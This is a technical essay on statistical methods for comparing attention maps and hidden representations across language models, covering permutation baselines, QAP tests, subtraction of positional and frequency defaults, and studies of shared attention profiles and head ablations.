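With 200 shuffles, the minimum that *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends, τ is the 191st of 201 scores. The smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. It can't be zero, because the real pairing counts as one of the possible pairings.

If we report the best match among many heads or layers, we have to find the best match again after each shuffle. We apply one shuffle of the texts to all heads of the second model, compute all the scores and then take the maximum.

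Suppose that scores for unrelated heads follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.05, as in the earlier example, and that a head's best match among ten candidates scores 0.85. The critical value for a single pair of heads is about 0.72, which gives a rescaled score of 0.46. But if all ten candidates are unrelated and their scores are independent, at least one exceeds 0.72 in 40% of cases. The critical value for the best of ten is about 0.77, which lowers the rescaled score to 0.35.

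The paper also compares other ways of using the shuffled scores. Subtracting their mean from the actual score works well, as does dividing the result by the distance from the mean to the maximum. Expressing the score in standard deviations above the mean is less reliable because the shuffled scores can be skewed.

### What calibration changed for hidden representations

The researchers applied the method to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 captioned images. Earlier work had reported that better language models have representations more like those of vision models. The table shows the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to the vision models. The first three measures compare representations as a whole, and the last compares only which items are each other's nearest neighbors.

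| measure | before calibration | after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| overlap between each item's ten nearest neighbors | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Most of the trend disappeared for the first three measures but remained for the last. All 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance with every kind of measure. With enough texts, even a very small agreement will be significant, so a low p-value is weak support for a claim that two models process text in much the same way.

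In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) use the same calibration but dispute the conclusion that only local neighborhoods converge. They argue that the earlier comparison changed two things at once, because the neighborhood measure is local and also ignores distances, considering only which items are linked. To separate these, they linked all the items in each model into a single network with the smallest possible total distance. They then measured the share of links that two models have in common, which reflects the whole collection but still ignores distances. This share stayed well above chance after calibration and generally rose with model ability. When they also required the lengths of the links to match, agreement weakened both locally and globally.

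Two models may rank words similarly by attention but give them different amounts. Spearman correlation measures only the similarity in ranking, while a correlation of log weights also depends on the amounts. If the two scores differ, the size of the remaining agreement depends on the statistic, and calibration can't determine which one to use.

### Swapping texts or swapping tokens

For hidden representations, the researchers shuffled whole items, such as images and their captions. For attention maps, we could shuffle either whole texts or the tokens within a text, which would test different things.

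On texts of 50 tokens, the maps of two pure previous-token heads always have a cosine of 1. If we pair one head's map of each text with the other head's map of a different text, the cosine is still 1. Every shuffled score equals the real one, so the p-value is 1, and we correctly find no evidence of a shared response to the text.

If we instead shuffle the tokens of one map, moving each token's row and column together, the average cosine drops to 0.02, because on average only one of the 50 nonzero cells still lands on a nonzero cell in the other map. The real score of 1 is then far above chance, and the p-value would almost certainly be the smallest possible. Shuffling removes the positional defaults that swapping texts keeps in the baseline, so the test counts them as agreement.

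Swapping texts, like any comparison of different documents, doesn't control for punctuation or word frequency. Two models would pass the test even if their attention maps were similar only at commas. We can subtract the effects of punctuation and word frequency first, or use one of the shuffles that preserve them.

The texts must also be interchangeable. If half are chat logs and half are scientific abstracts, swapping between the groups destroys the layout that texts of one kind share, and the baseline will be too low. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends restricted shuffles in such cases. For attention maps, this would mean swapping only texts of the same kind and similar length. Excerpts from the same document should move together, since they aren't independent.

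### Permutation tests for network data

Social scientists have a similar problem when they compare tables of relationships, such as who trusts whom and who works with whom. Their standard solution is the quadratic assignment procedure, based on a test that the statistician Mantel proposed in 1967 to find out whether cases of a disease cluster geographically. The procedure reorders the rows and columns of one table in the same way, so each person keeps all their relationships but takes another person's place in the table.

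Dekker, Krackhardt and Snijders (2007), in *Sensitivity of MRQAP Tests to Collinearity and Autocorrelation Conditions*, explain why ordinary significance tests fail here. These tests treat every cell as a separate observation, but cells in the same row or column depend on one another. The false positive rate can then exceed 50% in a test designed to keep it at 5%. A 50-token attention map, for example, has 1,275 permitted weights. If two models both attend strongly to one comma near the start, dozens of weights in its column will agree, and an ordinary test will count each as separate evidence.

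The procedure assumes that the people in the table are interchangeable. *A caveat on the use of the quadratic assignment procedure* (Krackhardt, 1992) warned that a growing number of articles used it where it may not be appropriate. It may not suit causal attention maps either, because tokens have a fixed order, and reordering them puts weights above the diagonal, where the causal mask allows none. The previous-token example shows how misleading the result can be.

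An extended version of the procedure controls for other variables. We could use it to ask whether model B's map helps predict model A's map once we know the defaults. But it matters what we shuffle:

- Shuffling B's original map breaks its connection with the defaults, which the real data contain.
- Shuffling A's original map tests whether A's map is related to anything at all, including the defaults.
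- In a method that Dekker and colleagues call double semi-partialing, we first subtract from B's map what the defaults predict. We then shuffle only the residuals and test whether the real ones predict A's map better than the shuffled ones do. Farine provides code for this in the R package asnipe.

In simulations, double semi-partialing and a related method that also shuffles residuals were the most reliable across a wide range of conditions. All the methods worked better with a standardized statistic, such as a partial correlation, than with a raw regression coefficient.

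They all became unreliable when the data were extremely skewed and the control variables had a strong influence. Raw attention weights often have both problems, since a few weights are very large and the sink dominates. Taking logarithms and removing the first column should help with both. For whole maps, shuffling the residuals between texts also seems safer than shuffling them between tokens, because it keeps them below the diagonal. Per-token profiles have no diagonal, so shuffling between tokens is reasonable there once we have removed the effect of position.

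### Between the floor and the ceiling

A score is easier to interpret as a share of the distance from the floor to the seed ceiling:

$$\text{scaled agreement} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

This is the chance correction described above, with the agreement between retrained copies in place of perfect similarity. In the study by Maiorca and colleagues, two models agree at 0.761 on the same document and at 0.014 on different documents. Two copies of Pythia-410M that differ only in the random seed agree at 0.900. The scaled agreement is

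$$\frac{0.761-0.014}{0.900-0.014} = 0.84.$$

After we remove position, two models from the study thus share about 84% as much as two training runs of one model do. If we use each model's agreement with the consensus instead, we get (0.867 − 0.015)/(0.942 − 0.015) = 0.92. This higher figure isn't better evidence, because averaging over many models should raise 0.84 to about its square root, which is 0.92.

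The ceiling is approximate, because it comes from one small model and the comparison includes models with up to 117 billion parameters. Nobody knows how well retrained copies of the largest models would agree. If we used the ceiling from the 14-million-parameter Pythia models, which is about 0.65, the scaled agreement would be 1.17, and a share can't exceed 1. Pairs of a base model and its chat version reach 1.08 even with the ceiling from the 410-million-parameter model.

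The compared texts were also longer in the Pythia runs, with a median of 5,676 characters per document against 4,784.5 in the main study, because all the Pythia models share one tokenizer and reach the same point in each document. Retrained copies also have the same training data, so the ceiling includes quirks that models from different laboratories wouldn't share.

The choice of floor matters at least as much. The floor of 0.014 excludes only a profile shape common to all documents. Agreement on generated documents, such as random DNA letters, gives a stricter floor of 0.409. The table combines both floors with the measured ceiling and with a guessed ceiling of 0.95 for larger models.

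| floor | ceiling of 0.900 | ceiling of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| different documents, 0.014 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| generated documents, 0.409 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The stricter floor may be too high, because the generated documents still contain some patterns, or too low, because random letters and symbols lack ordinary text's mix of common and rare words.

### Deleting punctuation from the comparison

We can also test a default without fitting a formula, by leaving the tokens it favors out of the score. The punctuation test that Maiorca and colleagues ran, described earlier, works this way. Agreement between two models changes in the same way as agreement with the consensus:

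| characters in the comparison | share of the text | one model and the consensus | two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 100% | 0.867 | 0.761 |
| all except punctuation | 90.8% | 0.871 | 0.766 |
| all except punctuation and whitespace | 87.6% | 0.873 | 0.771 |

Deleting the punctuation raised the agreement slightly. If a shared preference for punctuation had produced much of the agreement, it would have fallen. In another version of the test, which used plain attention weights and included the generated documents, deleting punctuation alone lowered agreement from 0.840 to 0.836, and deleting whitespace as well raised it to 0.846. None of these changes is much larger than 0.01, so attention to punctuation marks themselves explains almost none of the agreement between profiles.

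Punctuation could still affect the score indirectly, for example if both models favored the first word after every period. The test is also weak evidence about whole maps, where punctuation can receive a large share of a row's attention and affect the cosine much more.

We can't delete word frequency, since every word has one, but we can compare words only with others that are about equally common. In the earlier example of two models that share only a preference for the rarer half of the words, the Spearman correlation is 0.75 overall but zero within each half. Scoring each frequency band separately and averaging the results would remove this default agreement without assuming any particular curve. Each band would need enough words per document to give a stable correlation.

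### When subtraction removes real agreement

Frequency and position are also related to meaning and grammar, since rare words tend to be informative and neighboring words are often grammatically related. If two models attend to a name because it identifies who a story is about, subtracting a frequency term will remove some of that attention as if it came only from the name's frequency. This removes real agreement, an error known as over-correction.

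We can calculate the size of this effect. If the defaults predict a share *t* of the variance in both models' profiles, in the same way, then an overall agreement of *r* leaves

$$r_{\text{left}} = \frac{r-t}{1-t}.$$

Suppose that two models agree at 0.761 purely because both attend to informative words, and that informativeness correlates at 0.5 with rarity. Neither model prefers rare words as such, but frequency still predicts 0.761 × 0.5² = 19% of the variance in each profile, and subtracting that part lowers the agreement to 0.70. We would wrongly conclude that a frequency default explained part of the original score.

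The same problem affects distance. For example, the BERT head that linked nouns to the nouns they modify was hardly more accurate than always choosing the next word. A distance term would remove nearly all of that head's attention pattern, whether the pattern came from grammar or from a tendency to attend to the next word. Ordinary text can't separate these two explanations when they predict the same weights, so we would need texts in which the related word isn't the next one.

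### Using the order of subtraction to set bounds

When two factors overlap, the one we fit first gets credit for everything they both predict. Fitting them in both orders therefore gives a range for the remaining agreement instead of a single value. Suppose word frequency alone predicts 15% of the variance in each model's profile, grammar alone predicts 22%, and the two together predict 27%. If we fit frequency first, it gets the full 15%. If we fit grammar first, frequency adds only 27 − 22 = 5%, so the other 10% could belong to either factor.

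| what we subtract | share of the variance | agreement left from 0.761 |
|---|---|---|
| everything that frequency predicts | 15% | 0.72 |
| only what frequency predicts beyond grammar | 5% | 0.75 |

We get the lower figure if we count all the overlap as a default, and the higher one if we count it all as a response to grammar. The two figures are close here, so how we divide the overlap doesn't matter much.

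The range covers only the factors we measured. Grammar labels don't capture everything about meaning, so some of the 5% could still be a response to meaning that correlates with frequency. Occasionally, two factors together predict more than the sum of what each predicts alone. Frequency's share is then larger when we fit it last than when we fit it first, so the two bounds swap.

Maiorca and colleagues predicted the consensus profile of their 67 models from five groups of word properties: position, surface form (such as length, punctuation and capital letters), frequency, predictability from context, and grammatical role. They used 550 documents of English prose and tested the predictions on documents they hadn't used for fitting. Frequency predicted the profile to some extent on its own, but leaving it out of the full set made little difference. The other properties evidently carry much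 of the same information, so we would attribute a noticeable share of the prediction to frequency if we fitted it first and very little if we fitted it last.

All five groups together had a correlation of 0.52 with the consensus profile, while a single model's profile had a correlation of 0.88 with it. From these two numbers, we can estimate how much agreement would be left if we subtracted everything that the properties predict:

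1. By the earlier formula for averaging, a correlation of 0.88 with the consensus corresponds to about 0.78 between two models.
2. The properties should have a correlation of about 0.52 × 0.88 = 0.46 with a single model's profile, so they predict 21% of its variance.
3. The agreement left is (0.78 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21), or about 0.72.

This estimate deliberately over-corrects, because it subtracts grammar and predictability along with the defaults. Even so, agreement falls only from 0.78 to 0.72. The lower figure isn't a strict lower limit, because the regression adds up the effects of the properties and would miss a preference that applies only to certain combinations, such as rare words at the start of a sentence. The calculation also assumes that the properties predict attention in the same way in every model. And because it uses per-token profiles, it doesn't measure how much agreement would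 remain about which words attend to which.

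## What the remaining agreement reflects

With the effect of position removed, the per-token profiles of two language models still correlate at 0.761 on average in the 67-model comparison by Maiorca and colleagues. Word frequency seems to explain little of this correlation. Grammatical role and predictability in context explain more, but most of the shared profile doesn't correspond to any word property the researchers measured. They argue that models attend to the same words because the models make similar predictions. The agreement doesn't extend to single heads, which can have the same attention pattern in two models but opposite effects on a task.

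### Predicting the profile from word properties

The regression from the previous section predicts the shared profile, the average over all 67 models, from five groups of word properties. For each word in 550 documents of English prose, Maiorca and colleagues measured:

- its position in the document
- its surface form, which covers length, punctuation, capital letters and whether it stands at the edge of a sentence
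- its frequency, both in outside text and within the documents
- its predictability in context, and that of the next token
- its grammatical role, which covers its part of speech, its relation to the word it depends on, how many words depend on it and how deeply it is embedded in the sentence

Predictability combines two measures. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave the actual word, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Entropy measures how uncertain the prediction was before the word appeared.

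The researchers used a ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small to avoid fitting noise. With all five groups, its predictions had the correlation of 0.52 with the shared profile mentioned earlier, against 0.88 for a single model's profile. The groups differ in how much they contribute:

| group of properties | rank as the only predictor | loss when removed from the full set |
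|---|---|---|
| grammatical role | first | among the two largest |
| surface form | second | little |
| predictability | third | among the two largest |
| frequency | fourth | little |
| position | predicts nothing | none |

Position predicts nothing because the researchers had already subtracted its effect, so this result mainly confirms that the subtraction worked.

Frequency and predictability overlap because rare words are usually hard to predict, but an uncommon word like "Angeles" is almost certain after "Los". The other properties in the set can largely replace frequency, but none can replace predictability. This suggests that how surprising a word is in context matters more than how rare it is overall.

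Part of speech may account for some of the apparent preference for rare words. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports that early layers give more weight to content words, such as nouns and verbs, than to function words, such as "the" and "of". This difference holds at all positions but disappears in later layers. Function words are the most common words in English, so extra weight on content words would also look like a preference for rare words.

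The same paper finds that each architecture has its own positional profile, which stays the same when the words are scrambled. Subtracting position can therefore remove differences between models as well as similarities.

### What a correlation of 0.52 means

The correlation of 0.52 means that word properties explain roughly 27% of the variance in the shared profile (0.52 squared), compared with 77% for a single model's profile. The five groups therefore leave unexplained almost three quarters of the variation in how the models rank words.

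Hardly any of the variance that the regression leaves unexplained is noise. Averaging 67 profiles that correlate with one another at about 0.78 leaves only about 0.4% of the variance to differences specific to individual models. The models share the rest of the unexplained variance. It could reflect a response to meaning, such as extra attention to words that identify the topic. It could also include defaults that a linear fit misses.

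The regression does rule out a very strong frequency default. In the earlier example, two models that shared only a preference for the rarer half of the words correlated at 0.75. If all 67 models behaved like that, frequency alone would predict their average profile with a correlation of about 0.75, but all five groups together reach only 0.52.

If the preference were weaker, and frequency alone correlated at 0.40 with the shared profile, frequency would explain 16% of the variance in that profile and about 12% in a single model's. Subtracting it would lower the agreement between two models from 0.78 to 0.75. Subtracting all five groups lowers the agreement to 0.72, by the calculation in the previous section.

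### Why similar predictions could lead to similar attention

Maiorca and colleagues start from the fact that training pushes all these models toward the same target, the actual probabilities of the next token. If two models make nearly the same predictions, and still do when one input token changes slightly, they must depend on that token to a similar degree.

To make this precise, they define each token's influence. A token enters the model as a vector. We move the vector of token *s* slightly and measure how much the logits (the raw scores for every possible next token) change at position *t*. The Jacobian block $J_{ts}$ is the table of these slopes, and token *s*'s share of the total influence is

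$$j_s = \frac{\sum_{t\ge s}\lVert J_{ts}\rVert}{\sum_{s'}\sum_{t\ge s'}\lVert J_{ts'}\rVert}.$$

Their theorem concerns two models whose logits stay close on a text and also when any one token's vector moves a little. Informally, such models must have nearly the same influence profile if three assumptions hold:

- **Smoothness:** the slopes change only gradually as a token's vector moves.
- **Preceding-token dependence:** every prediction depends to some minimum degree on the last token the model has read.
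- **Lag decay:** the dependence on earlier tokens falls toward zero with distance, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the text.

The main step of the proof is short. Suppose the two models' logits never differ by more than δ. When a token's vector moves by a distance *r*, the resulting changes in the logits can differ by at most 2δ, so the average slopes differ by at most 2δ/*r*. Smoothness limits how far these averages can be from the slopes at the starting point, which adds at most *Mr*, where *M* is the maximum rate at which the slopes change. The total is smallest at $r = \sqrt{2\delta/M}$:

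$$\frac{2\delta}{r} + Mr = 2\sqrt{2M\delta}.$$

If δ is 0.01 and *M* is 0.5, the best step is 0.2, and the slopes differ by at most 0.2. Making the predictions four times as close halves this limit.

The other two assumptions extend the result from single slopes to shares of influence. Lag decay prevents many small differences at long distances from adding up. Preceding-token dependence keeps the total influence large enough that dividing by it doesn't magnify the differences.

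### Gaps between the theorem and attention

The theorem covers influence, and the only evidence linking influence to attention is empirical. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlations reported earlier were 0.53 with plain attention weights and 0.64 with value-weighted ones. Maiorca and colleagues also argue informally for the link, but only for a single layer with its attention weights held fixed. Real models have many layers, and changing a token also changes the attention weights.

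The theorem also assumes that both models receive the same input vectors and that their logits can be compared token by token. Real models learn their own input vectors, and most pairs in the 67-model comparison have different tokenizers.

The proof's numerical limit is probably too loose to be useful. In the models Maiorca and colleagues examined, between a fifth and a third of the influence came from more than 512 tokens back. The proof uses a cutoff distance and allows for complete disagreement beyond it. With a cutoff at 512 tokens, this distant influence alone would let the two profiles differ by at least 0.8 to 1.3, on a scale where 2 means no overlap. A longer cutoff reduces this part of the limit but raises the other part. The researchers don't use their measurements to calculate the limit.

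Across 26 pairs of models that share a tokenizer, the closer two models' predictions were, the more similar their influence profiles were, with a rank correlation of −0.88 between the gap in predictions and the agreement. Agreement between attention profiles also fell as the gap in predictions grew, but only within each tokenizer group, not across all pairs. Both models in each pair come from the same family (Pythia, Qwen2.5 or SmolLM2). The pairs with the closest predictions are probably also the closest in size, so we can't be sure that similar predictions explain the agreement.

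Another result suggests that shared influence isn't the whole explanation. Across 16 models, the influence profiles of two models correlated at 0.63, while their plain attention profiles correlated at 0.77. If attention were similar only because it follows influence, it should agree less than influence does. We can estimate the expected agreement by multiplying the correlations along the chain, from one model's attention to its influence, then to the other model's influence and its attention:

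$$0.53 \times 0.63 \times 0.53 = 0.18.$$

Even if two models had identical influence profiles, the product along the chain would be less than 0.3. Noise in the influence estimates lowers these products, so the true values are higher by an unknown amount. But unless the noise is severe, models must also share some attention patterns that influence doesn't reflect. These may include defaults based on the kind of word.

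### Models without attention

If next-token prediction produces the shared profile, models without attention should have it too. Mamba is one such model. It keeps a fixed-size running summary that it updates with every token, instead of looking back at individual tokens.

Maiorca and colleagues estimated the influence profiles of four Mamba models, with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 documents and compared them with the average attention profile of the 67 models. The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.47, compared with 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the only transformer in the test. All were far higher than the correlations for a profile based on position alone and for the same model's influence profile on a different document.

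The shared profile therefore doesn't require the attention mechanism. But this doesn't show that the profile comes from meaning. A Mamba model also learns which words are rare and where sentences end, and it could depend more on rare words and words at sentence ends regardless of the text's meaning.

Mamba models can also have something like a first-token sink. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified version in which the layers form a continuous process with fixed parameters. It proves that, from almost any starting point, the vectors of all later tokens converge exponentially fast to the first token's vector or its opposite. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, a trained model, concentration on the first token increased with depth and dominated in the later layers. This concentration can't explain the correlations of 0.42 to 0.47, because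 the scoring method uses ranks and subtracts position, but it shows that a default doesn't have to come from attention.

### Where the agreement weakens

On the generated documents described earlier, which have little linguistic structure, a model's agreement with the average of the others fell from 0.87 to 0.61. In a second, larger collection scored with 12 models, it fell from 0.84 to 0.50.

The prediction-based account does not easily explain this drop. With random DNA letters, no model can do much better than giving the four letters equal probabilities, so good models should make similar predictions and therefore have similar profiles. One possible explanation is that these predictions hardly depend on any particular token, which would make the shares of influence mostly noise. The assumption of preceding-token dependence excludes this case.

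Models also differ in how much each head contributes. Raw attention totals can't measure this, because every row of an attention map sums to one and all heads in a model therefore have the same total. Maiorca and colleagues instead weight attention by the size of the heads' outputs and calculate each head's share of the total. Since heads have no counterparts in other models, the researchers group them into ten bands by relative depth and correlate the resulting ten numbers between models.

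| comparison | number | correlation |
|---|---|---|
| one model on two halves of the documents | 67 models | 0.99 |
| a model and one derived from it | 17 pairs | 0.99 |
| same family | 55 pairs | 0.78 |
| same architecture, different family | 108 pairs | 0.82 |
| different architecture | 2,031 pairs | 0.37 |

The shares are approximate because the researchers stored only the average size of the value vectors in each layer. A separate measure, the size of each head's output, gave a similar 0.44 across architectures.

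The 0.37 isn't directly comparable with 0.761, because the first is a correlation over ten numbers and the second over thousands. But architecture clearly matters much more here. Sharing an architecture raised agreement between per-token profiles by only 0.03, while here it accounts for the difference between 0.37 and 0.82. Two models can therefore attend to the same words, with much of that attention occurring at different depths.

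### Similar patterns with different roles

Even when two heads have almost the same attention map, they may do different things, because their value and output matrices can differ.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B). In one task, the model should continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with an average over the prompts, and measured the change in accuracy. Before any changes, the models' accuracy was 90%, 88% and 59%, respectively.

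| heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| attend to the previous token | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| attend to the correct name | +7 | −17 | −18 |

Strong previous-token heads have nearly the same map in every model, yet removing them ruined Pythia's performance on the task and improved OLMoE's accuracy. For the other two kinds of heads, Xu also removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, which changed accuracy by between −11 and +3 points on average. The 17-point drop in OLMo is therefore weak evidence, because removing random heads lowered accuracy there by about 10 points.

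How much the same heads matter also depends on the task. In OLMoE, removing the previous-token heads lowered the score by 38 points when the task was to recall which of two people lived in which city, and by 58 points when it was to continue sequences such as the days of the week.

Heads with attention sinks can be misleading too. For the city task, Xu selected the five heads in Pythia that stood out for attending to the right city. Removing them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token, and Xu suggests that their output interfered with the answer. In OLMo, all five heads selected this way attended mainly to the first token, but three improved performance on the task, one reduced it and one had almost no effect.

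Accuracy can understate a head's role. Removing the heads that attend to the repeated name hardly changed OLMoE's accuracy, but it cut the correct name's average lead in logits from 3.95 to 0.95. Other heads may also compensate for the ones removed. Either problem could make a useful head look unimportant, but they don't easily explain why removing previous-token heads has opposite effects in two models.

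A head's attention pattern does sometimes match its function. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) describes an experiment that blocked only the attention typical of induction heads, which runs from each token to whatever followed earlier tokens of the same category. In InternLM2-20B, this reduced performance almost as much as removing the heads completely, with a difference of at most 4.1%. Induction depends on what the text contains, so it may be better evidence of a head's function than previous-token attention is.

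*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* also links heads' attention patterns to their roles, across languages. To find heads that affect verb agreement, the researchers copied each head's output from a prompt with one subject into a prompt with another. Many heads that mattered in two languages divided their attention similarly between the pronoun, the verb's infinitive and the rest of the prompt. But each comparison was within one model, where a head uses the same value and output matrices for every language. To test whether the link holds between models, we could match heads across models by their attention maps on the same texts, remove each matched pair, and check whether both models get worse at the same tasks.
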